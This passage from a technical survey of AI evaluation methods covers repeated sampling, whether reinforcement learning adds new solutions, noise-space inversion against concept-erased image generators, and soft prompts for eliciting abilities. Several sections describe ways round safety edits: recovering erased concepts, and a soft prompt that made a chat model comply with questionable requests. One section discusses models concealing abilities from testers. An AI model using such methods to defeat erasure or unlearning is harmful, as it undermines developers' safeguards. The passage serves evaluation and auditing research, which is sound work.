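To go beyond a single fixed sentence, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment. They sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In three of four cases, they correctly forecast whether the term would appear in more than 50% of answers to the worst query.

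All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This holds in the experiments because both sets come from the same pool. In real use the queries may shift, for example when a jailbreak spreads, and the forecast can't account for that. Jones and colleagues suggest that monitoring during deployment would help, since the developer could keep updating the forecast with new queries.

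### Reinforcement learning and the producible set

Repeated sampling is also the main evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it lets the model produce new solutions or only makes solutions it could already produce more likely.

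In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one draw, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 draws. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

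A toy example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem in one draw rises from 15.5% to 45%. The average chance of solving it at least once in 256 draws falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model will probably not solve B in that many draws. With 30,000 draws, it would have a 95% chance of solving B, so a crossover at 256 draws shows only that some solutions have become too rare to find reliably in that many draws.

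Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems the trained model solved. On two contest problems, they measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

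One objection is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. By this measure, RLVR improved results at every number of draws. The probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues described show that the concern is reasonable, but guessing is unlikely to explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess would have to pass a set of tests. They also read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

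*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the most detailed comparison since then, covering 20 trained models with eight answers drawn per problem. Yang divides the gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing the answer within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight draws. To allow for luck, Yang subtracts from the third part the base model's successes on problems the trained model failed to solve. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets.

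Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight about two thirds of the time. Yang therefore checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and that result held for only five. For 121 of the 144, Yang drew 56 more answers from the base model, which solved 87. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-14B, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

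Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why plain RLVR rarely adds solutions. The common training method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ for a group of answers to the same problem:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are zero, so $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and groups of eight answers, more than 99% of groups contain no success.

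Cai and colleagues got around this by first training the model on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems near or just beyond what it could solve in 256 draws, then applying reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by half a point. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so this result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

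Other work suggests that the type of reward and the starting point matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a target answer about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only the finished answer failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The original model could already produce that answer, though, and 256 draws would have included it at least once about 72% of the time. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Yang notes that researchers have also reported new solutions after unusually long training.

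On this evidence, training that rewards only correct final answers mostly makes solutions the model can already produce more likely, at least when it starts from a finished model. Extra guidance, an earlier start or much longer training may expand what the model can produce. Even the narrower effect matters to evaluators, because if a model solves a dangerous task once in 200 draws before this training, the training could make that success routine without teaching the model anything new.

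### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Someone who runs a model unattended needs it to succeed on every call. If each draw succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ draws succeed is $p^k$. A model that succeeds on 90% of draws will almost certainly succeed at least once in 16 draws, but has only an 18.5% chance of succeeding in all 16.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both what models can produce and what they tend to produce on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four variants each. Kelly and colleagues drew six answers per prompt from each of 18 models. They estimated the chance that four answers to a prompt would all be correct as $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$, where $c$ is the number of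 correct answers among the six. A prompt with five correct answers therefore scores one third. Multiplying the scores of a family's four prompts gives the estimated chance that all 16 answers, four per prompt, would be correct.

| Model | One draw | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
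| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single draw and by 29.4 points on all 16 draws. Refusals account for 4.4 points of its shortfall.

Almost every model solved almost every family at least once in 16 draws, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability. That measure is lenient, because a model gets full credit for a family even if it fails three of the four variants every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are nearly identical, which means it tends to fail the same prompts on every draw. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from prompts it got right only some of the time.

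More reasoning before the answer mainly improved consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded in all 16 draws for 80.5% of families on its high reasoning setting and 63.1% on its low setting, while its chance of at least one success was 100% on both. The gains were large in mathematics and small in vision, and visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers.

These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, but each person tried a question only once, so there is no human score for 16 successes in a row.

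### When sampling overstates or understates a risk

A success among many draws is useful only to someone who can recognize it. Hayes and colleagues point out that a thief can check a credit card number by other means, so extracting it on the sixth attempt is as harmful as on the first. A novice who asks for a chemical procedure may have no way to check the answers. With a 1% success rate, 299 draws will probably contain about three correct procedures. A novice who picks an answer at random still has a 1% chance of getting a correct one, however many answers the model provides.

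An imperfect check helps in proportion to how many wrong answers it rejects. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.01$, a check that accepts 10% of wrong answers raises the chance that an accepted answer is correct to about 9%, and one that accepts 1% of them raises it to about 50%. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when the correct one is rare. Pass@k therefore overstates the risk from users who can't test what they get, but it describes the risk from attackers on computer systems quite well, because they can run each program and see whether it works.

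Sampling understates the risk when the test is much smaller than the deployment, as in the earlier malware example. The risk can also build up to a high level even though no single query is likely to succeed, as Jones and colleagues found in some cases in their data.

A test with fixed prompts also misses what users could get by changing them. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to as many as 800, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced more of several books, although it did not reproduce parts of some books at any length they tried.

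## Searching the noise inputs of image generators

Someone who finds promising starting noise for an image generator can improve on it in small steps, because a slight change to the noise usually changes the picture only slightly. Researchers also search the noise to test whether a model that no longer draws something on request could still draw it.

### From noise to picture and back

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes each picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

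$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the mixture goes from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and gradually removes the noise the network predicts, over perhaps 50 steps. The network also receives an embedding of the prompt at every step, so the same starting noise produces different pictures for "a church" and "a dog".

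Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on a compressed picture of $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The starting noise is a latent vector of the same size. If the sampler, the procedure that carries out the steps, is deterministic, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. Other samplers add a little fresh noise at each step.

The simplest search is to try many seeds and keep the best picture. A searcher who has the model's weights and a numerical score, such as a network's rating of beauty, can instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the noise that would improve the score most. *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (Deckers, Peters and Potthast, 2023) applies the same technique to the prompt's embedding. One of its methods learns an embedding that reproduces one seed's picture with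 any other seed, so a user who loved the bicycle from seed 43 could keep it.

Inversion starts with a finished picture and runs the denoising steps backwards to find noise that would produce it. Like searching for an exact text, this produces no new content.

### What a seed controls

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested 1,024 ordinary seeds, running each with 22,512 prompts on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the faster SDXL Turbo, for a total of about 46 million pictures. It scored each seed by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The ranking largely held on a second set of prompts, which suggests that the gap was not only luck from picking the extremes of 1,024 seeds.

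Seeds also affected style and layout. Some tended to give greyscale pictures regardless of the prompt, and seed 0 occasionally added a thick dark border on the left. The seed largely determined the position and size of a given kind of object, such as a horse. A classifier was more than 99.9% accurate at identifying which of the 1,024 seeds had produced a picture, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. An evaluator who runs every prompt with the same seed may therefore mistake that seed's peculiarities for the model's default tendencies.

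### Building a small search space from a few seeds

Searching all 16,384 numbers by trial and error takes too many attempts, and careless changes produce vectors unlike any noise the model received in training. Nearly all draws from a standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions have a length close to $\sqrt{D}$, which is 128 here. The average of two draws is only about 90 long, and diffusion models often make poor pictures from vectors this short.

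Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, deal with both problems by combining a few seed latents $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2 = 1, \qquad w_k \ge 0$$

With two seeds and equal weights, each weight is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the length returns to about 128. Because the squares of the weights must sum to 1, $K-1$ numbers describe the whole search space for $K$ seeds. Three seeds give a two-dimensional map, which an ordinary optimization program can explore using only a score for each picture.

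In one example, the prompt was for two astronauts playing badminton on the moon while drinking tea. Pictures from three random seeds scored 1.31, 1.61 and 1.64 on a measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, and the best picture on the map scored 1.96. The map contained 65,536 pictures, so a fair comparison would use the best picture from 65,536 random seeds. Willis and colleagues report that their search found substantially better results than standard sampling in their tests on images and proteins.

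Picking one of 65,536 pictures takes only 16 bits, so nearly everything in the astronaut picture must come from the weights, the prompt and the random seeds.

### Erased concepts

Developers sometimes want a trained model to stop drawing something, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that prompts for the concept produce something else. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The edit may redirect the prompt but leave the model able to draw the concept, or it may remove that ability, so that no prompt or other input produces the concept.

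They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten kinds of object and three painting styles. One of their searches was textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a made-up word from reference pictures while the model stays frozen (*M-ErasureBench*, 2025). In another test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognized other concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

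| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing the original's picture | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

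With an ordinary prompt, the seven methods for removing a concept look almost equally good. UCE and ESD-x edit only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. In models edited with either method, a learned embedding brought the concept back in at least about two thirds of pictures, as one would expect if the models could still produce the concept but tended not to.

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept, comes closest to making the model actually lose the concept. But it damaged other concepts much more than UCE did. Many searches will fail on a badly damaged model, so the 0.6% doesn't show that the method removed the concept cleanly.

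Some of the other tests are harder to interpret. In one, Lu and colleagues had the models fill a hole in a picture of the erased concept, and the classifier recognized the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method. But the hole covered only about a fifth of the picture, and they ran the classifier on the whole picture, so the part they supplied may explain much of the score.

Adding extra noise at each step raised the rate for ESD-u from 1.0% to 27.7%, but the researchers kept the best of 24 pictures per prompt. With a 1% chance per picture, 24 independent attempts would include a success about 21% of the time even without the extra noise. Two standard samplers that add fresh noise gave rates of 13% to 21% for three of the methods, while the usual deterministic sampler gave rates near zero. An erased model's default propensity may therefore depend on the choice of sampler, which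 is an ordinary software setting.

### Inverting pictures of erased concepts

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took pictures of six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. They inverted the pictures on models altered by nine concept-erasure methods, looking for noise inputs that would reproduce them. They then gave each model the noise they had found and compared the new picture with the original.

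The typical pixel error was only about 2% to 4% of the full brightness range. A classifier recognized the concept in 76% to 100% of the new pictures, depending on the concept, and no erased model differed from the never-erased model by more than four percentage points. Rusanovsky and colleagues also started from ten unrelated photographs and found ten widely separated noise vectors that all led to roughly the same picture, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by blocking one of them.

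These results are less conclusive than they look, because the noise vector is as large as the compressed picture and can hold all of it. The searcher also computed the vector from that picture. By contrast, choosing one of 1,024 seeds supplies only 10 bits of information.

### Whether the noise is plausible

If the noise vector merely contained a disguised copy of the picture, it might not look like random noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore calculated how plausible each vector $z$ was under the standard normal distribution, using the negative logarithm of its density:

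$$-\ln p(z) = \frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

For random draws with $D = 16{,}384$, this value averages about 23,247, with a standard deviation of about 91. A church picture gave noise with a value of about 23,050, roughly two standard deviations below the average. Cutting the same picture into small patches and shuffling them raised the value to about 23,890, seven standard deviations above the average. The model also reproduced the shuffled picture much less accurately, with a pixel error of about 18%. The method can therefore distinguish some pictures from a jumble, though this was a single example.

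To compare whole sets of pictures, the researchers measured the distance between the values for an erased concept and those for random noise, then divided it by the same distance for ordinary photographs. If erasure had made the concept implausible, this ratio should be high. For parachutes, the ratio was about 2.4 after erasure with ESD, one of the highest results, but it was already 2.2 in the original model. For churches, it was 2.0 with ESD and 2.1 in the original model, so erasure had barely changed the plausibility of the noise. This comparison can't show how the ratio would change if a model really lost a concept, though, because the original model could draw the concepts too.

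The formula also depends only on the vector's length, so a faint outline of a church, scaled to a length of 128, would count as perfectly typical noise. The ratio can mislead too. After a method called Scissorhands erased nudity, the noise for nude pictures was about 7 times as far from normal as in the original model, and the noise for ordinary photographs was about 12 times as far. The ratio was 0.80, which on its own suggests that the erasure had no effect.

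A noise vector can have a typical length even if only one random draw in a billion gives a similar picture. The test therefore doesn't show how often an erased model generates churches.

### Unrelated pictures and untrained networks

If a generator can reproduce pictures of things it never learned to draw, a recovered picture is poor evidence of retained knowledge. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) describes a generator that was trained on human faces but reproduced a picture of a horse almost exactly. Its input included a code for the picture's content as well as a noise map, so a search could adjust more than noise alone. The noise map contained visible traces of the picture and didn't look normally distributed.

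In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used inversion to reproduce human faces, churches, bedrooms and galaxies with a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. Fresh random noise gives only dogs, so the model could produce the other pictures but had practically no tendency to do so by default. When they added randomness to the denoising steps, a reproduced human face became more like a dog.

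The noise for these foreign pictures passed several geometric checks. For human faces and churches, for instance, the distances between vectors were within 1% of those for dogs. But a simple classifier could distinguish noise for foreign pictures from noise for dogs with 97% to 100% accuracy. Such a classifier would be a stricter test of plausibility than the vector's length.

Even an untrained network can appear to have stored pictures. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of the singer Taylor Swift on a network with random weights. Classifiers recognized the style in 48% of the new pictures and the singer in 86%. If a network always predicted zero noise, running the steps backwards would only dim a picture and running them forwards would brighten it again, which suggests how an untrained network might reproduce it.

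The squared length at step $t$ should be about $\alpha_t\|x_0\|^2 + (1-\alpha_t)D$ by the mixing formula, and the dimmed picture falls far below that. Xiang and colleagues added a penalty for vectors that were this short. With the penalty, the success rate on the untrained network dropped to zero for both sets, but the same search recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% to 74% of attempts on models from eight erasure methods.

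Xiang and colleagues conclude that these models still contain the visual knowledge. The control shows that the search doesn't work on just any network, but an untrained network has no knowledge of pictures at all, and the dog model shows that skill with one subject can be enough to reproduce another. A better control would be a model trained on the same data without any Van Gogh paintings. Lu and colleagues also lack such a control for their learned embeddings, and they need one because people use textual inversion to introduce new concepts to a model from a few reference pictures.

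Another kind of control varies what the searcher supplies. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the input the same and adjusted the erased model's internal activations, using directions computed from the original model. Cats returned in 62% to 81% of pictures for five of six erasure methods, compared with at most 6% for random directions of matching strength. Monet's style never returned. The random directions show that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough to bring cats back. But the effective directions came from a model that could still draw cats, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may have used the information they supplied to draw them.

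The best evidence for retained knowledge therefore comes from searches that succeed while supplying little information, especially if they succeed with some erasure methods and fail with others. The learned embeddings partly meet this standard, since the same procedure scored 71.2% on UCE and 6.2% on task vectors. Inversion doesn't meet it, because it reproduced nearly everything on nearly every model.

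### What carries over to language models

Inversion is trivial in a language model. Suppose the program chooses each token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and each token is assigned a range within that interval as wide as its probability. If "able" is assigned the range from 0.30 to 0.34, any number in that range produces "able". To get a particular text, the searcher only has to pick a number from the right range for each token. This works for any text and any model that samples from its full distribution, even an untrained one, so it is not evidence of what the model has learned.

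The probability that a language model produces a particular text is the share of all possible random numbers that lead to that text. An evaluator can calculate this probability exactly, as Hayes and colleagues do for memorized passages. For an image generator, an evaluator would normally have to try many seeds to estimate the share of noise inputs that produce an image of a church.

Gradient descent on the random numbers doesn't carry over to language models. A small change to the numbers usually leaves the token the same, while a slightly larger one can switch the token and change the rest of the text. The method of Willis and colleagues doesn't apply to ordinary token sampling either, because it needs continuous noise. A search can still use gradients to learn input vectors for a language model, much as textual inversion does.

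The distinction between avoiding and losing a concept also applies to language models, for example when a developer trains one to forget how to make a dangerous chemical. If a learned input vector makes the model produce the instructions, the evaluator should run the same search on a similar model whose training data never included them. If the search works equally well on that model, the result doesn't show that the first model retained the instructions.

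## Optimized input vectors in language models, and their control experiments

Soft prompts, which are learned vectors instead of text, can bring out behaviour that typed prompts miss. But their successes are hard to interpret because the vectors may have enough capacity to store the answers.

### How to train a soft prompt

The researcher needs a model with frozen weights and a set of examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a desired output $y_i$. The first step is to insert $n$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into the sequence, usually before the input. Their starting values can be random or copied from the embeddings of real tokens. The researcher then runs the model and computes the loss

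$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_n, x_i)$$

which falls as the desired outputs become more probable. Papers usually report this loss as an average per token.

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, then calculates how a small change to each number in the vectors would affect the loss. Gradient descent moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers it:

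$$v \leftarrow v - \eta \nabla_v L$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, and only the vectors change. After a few hundred or a few thousand repetitions, the researcher has a soft prompt that can be used with any new input.

Optimized input vectors, or soft prompts, don't translate into words. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so looking up the words nearest to a vector can mislead.

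### Conditional distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors to measure how accessible a behaviour is. The conditional distance is the smallest number that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold $T$:

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) \le T\}$$

Here $M$ is the model, $D$ is the distribution of examples, and $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss after training $n$ vectors. If one vector is enough to produce the behaviour, it is close to what the model already does, whereas a behaviour that needs hundreds is far from it. If no number is enough, inputs alone may be unable to produce the behaviour.

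In one of Nordby's tasks, the model had to find a path across a small board with obstacles. With a threshold of 0.7, the conditional distance was between 5 and 16 vectors for a model with 70 million weights, and between 2 and 4 for one with 410 million. These are ranges because Nordby tried only 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors.

Many tasks have no natural threshold. For these, Nordby defines a saturation point, the first number of vectors at which one more would improve the loss by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

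$$S(M, D) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) - L(M, D, n+1) \le \epsilon\}$$

This definition can set the saturation point too low. On one task, the loss was slightly worse with one vector than with none, but better with four. If the count started at zero, the formula would put the saturation point at zero. An evaluator should therefore look at the whole curve.

Both measures also depend on how well the search works. On the path task, the model with 410 million weights had a higher loss with 64 vectors than with 16, probably because Nordby had to stop the training early. A measured conditional distance is an upper bound because a longer search may find a shorter prompt.

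Nordby's main reason for using gradients is that a future model might conceal an ability from testers who can only type prompts. Concealing it from gradient descent should be harder, since gradient descent trained the model. This argument is about what a thorough search could do, and a particular search that fails may not have been thorough.

### Results on small models

Nordby ran the tests on a single consumer graphics card, using Pythia models and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The table shows the loss on examples not used to train the vectors.

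| Task | Model | No vectors | One vector | Most vectors tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | Pythia 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0 (64 vectors) |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase | Pythia 410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 0.0023 (64) |
| Find a path | Pythia 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.588 (64) |
| Predict chess moves | Pythia 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 0.91 (1,024) |
| Predict ordinary text | Pythia 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 (64) |
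| Predict ordinary text after chat training | TinyLlama 1.1B | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.294 (64) |

A loss of $L$ per token means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-L}$. On the one-token repetition task, a single vector raised this probability from about one in 400 million to 85%. Four vectors were enough for a nearly perfect score on all three Pythia models tested.

On chess, the typical probability rose from 9% to 40%, but even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no real chess ability, and that the vectors used many small mechanisms to imitate surface features such as the format of a move. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence of a skill unless someone also checks the outputs.

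The chess prompt was also very large. Nordby used a small trained network to produce each vector from the two players' ratings. With 1,024 vectors, these networks together contained about 100 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 160 million weights in the language model. For any one pair of ratings, the model received about 786,000 numbers.

Token skipping, a task in which the model had to predict the token eight places ahead instead of the next one, gives another reason to inspect outputs. One vector lowered the loss of Pythia 410M from 12.3 to 7.48, and 64 vectors lowered it to 7.10. Even then, the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of less than one in a thousand. Nordby saw no clear pattern in the outputs and suspected that the vectors mainly made common tokens more likely.

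Nordby also used ordinary text prediction as a control. The Pythia models had been trained entirely on this task, so a large gain would have suggested that they had been predicting less well than they could. Nordby found no gain on text from the models' training data.

The chat experiment tested whether a soft prompt could undo the training that had turned TinyLlama into an assistant. Without a soft prompt, the chat model's loss on ordinary web text was 0.0245 higher than the original model's. With a soft prompt of 64 vectors on each model, the difference fell by nearly two thirds, to 0.0087. The chat model still tended to write dialogues, but it complied much more readily with questionable requests. Nordby had trained the vectors only to predict general web text, with no examples chosen to teach misbehaviour, so the vectors themselves are unlikely to have taught the model to comply. However,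 the evidence for the change in behaviour is a selection of sample outputs, not a count.

### Whether the vectors contain the answer

In the repetition task, Nordby trained the soft prompt's vectors to make the model produce a particular phrase after unrelated text. The longest phrase was "the great and terrible meowster jones". The model's weights may well include general mechanisms for repeating text, but only the soft prompt could have specified which phrase to repeat.

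A single vector can hold far more than a nine-token phrase. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for each passage to make a frozen model reproduce it, a technique known as token cramming. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to recover a 1,568-token passage from an old book.

Kuratov and colleagues got the same maximum with amateur fiction published after the model's release, so the passages didn't have to be familiar to the model. They still recovered 792 tokens from one vector when the text was a random sequence of words from a list, which the model could neither have memorized nor easily predicted.

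A fairer measure of what the vector contributes is the information gain. Let $H_{\text{model}}$ be the number of bits needed to specify the passage using the model's own predictions, and $H_{\text{model+vector}}$ the number needed once the vector is in place:

$$C_H = H_{\text{model}} - H_{\text{model+vector}}$$

A token that the model predicts with probability 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and one that it predicts with certainty takes none. The information gain therefore excludes whatever the model could have predicted on its own. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was about 4,870 bits on old books, 4,770 on new fiction and 4,540 on random words. The random passages were shorter because each token used more of the same capacity.

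Kuratov and colleagues counted a length as recoverable if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens at every step. Supplying those tokens hides the effect of early errors on later predictions. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors were nearly always in the first two tokens, and that one early error could lead to errors throughout the rest of the output. When they repeated the 1,568-token experiment, Llama 3.1 8B got 99.96% of tokens right with the correct earlier tokens supplied, but only about 40% on average when it continued from its own output.

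They solved this by starting with a single token and training the vector until the model reproduced it. They then added the next token, continued training from the same vector, and repeated this until they could not find a working vector within the search budget. With the resulting vectors, the model recalled an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly without any help, an information gain of about 4,400 bits.

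This is enough capacity for the answer key to a large examination. Choosing one of four options takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the answers to 2,000 four-option questions take

$$2{,}000 \times 2 = 4{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

which is less than the gain from one vector. A model that already knew some of the answers would need even less. If it gave the correct option a 60% chance and divided the rest equally among the other three, each answer would take about 1.6 bits and the whole key about 3,200. A typed prompt would need at least 236 tokens to carry 4,000 bits, assuming a vocabulary of 128,256 and no wasted capacity.

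This comparison of capacities does not show that anyone has stored an answer key in a vector. Reciting a passage in order is also easier in one respect than answering questions, because the model doesn't have to find the right entry. With an answer key, the same vector would precede every question, and the model would have to match each question to its answer, which may reduce the usable capacity considerably. But a researcher who trains a soft prompt on 2,000 questions and reports its score on the same questions can't rule out that the vectors encode the answers.

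Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, demonstrated the problem on chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights, several times larger than any Nordby tested. They trained soft prompts to produce strings of random characters. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for 400. With 94 possible characters, each carries about 6.6 bits, so the 150-character string contains about 980 bits that could only have come from the vector. Their search budget was limited, and they don't treat these lengths as maximums.

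### Damage to other abilities

A crammed vector can also interfere with the rest of the model's work. Tarasov and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and trained a separate vector to reproduce the opening text of each question. They then placed the vector in front of that text, so the model still had all the information it would normally have, and had the model choose among the four answers.

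With an optimized input vector, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, where random guessing gives 25%. On a third benchmark, which required the model to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero because none of the outputs contained a valid answer. A random vector barely reduced accuracy on that benchmark, so the optimization caused the harm, not just the presence of an unfamiliar input.

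Tarasov and colleagues then blocked the model's access to the vector at selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on the questions but destroyed recall. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, made little difference. This suggests that the vector controls the early stages of processing and that the model doesn't use it as a summary of the passage.

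An evaluator could therefore test a soft prompt on tasks unrelated to its target. A sharp drop in performance would suggest that the vectors are overriding the model's ordinary computation. Steady performance would tell the evaluator less, since the vectors might supply a few answers without disturbing anything else.

### Testing on new tasks

A soft prompt might store the answers to its training questions, so researchers usually train it on some tasks and test it on others. Stored answers don't help with new questions, provided that the two sets of tasks don't overlap or paraphrase each other. This test is more important for soft prompts than for text prompts, because the bound that Yu and colleagues proved for text prompts does not cover vectors.

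An experiment by Tarasov and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They built each vector from a weighted combination of 256 directions, so that

$$e = Wz + b$$

where $W$ and $b$ define the directions and a starting point, and $z$ contains the 256 weights. When they trained $W$ and $b$ jointly on 50 passages, with a separate $z$ for each, SmolLM2 1.7B recovered 742 tokens per passage on average. The result looked like a general scheme for encoding text. But when they froze $W$ and $b$ and trained only a new $z$ for each of 50 other passages, the average fell to 8.7 tokens. The shared part had adapted to the particular passages in the training set.

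The vectors may supply a general method instead of particular answers, and testing on new tasks can't rule this out because a general method works on new questions too. Nordby's chess prompt improved predictions of games from a month that was not in its training data. But Nordby had trained the prompt on about 28 million tokens of chess, so the prompt itself may have supplied some of the regularities of chess notation. A good score on new tasks shows that the model and prompt together have a general skill, but not how much of that skill the model had beforehand.

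### Limiting the size of the prompt

A smaller prompt has less room for answers or methods. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, in line with the limit Meyer and colleagues proved. Llama 3.2 1B recovered 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16 vectors, or 14 times as many.

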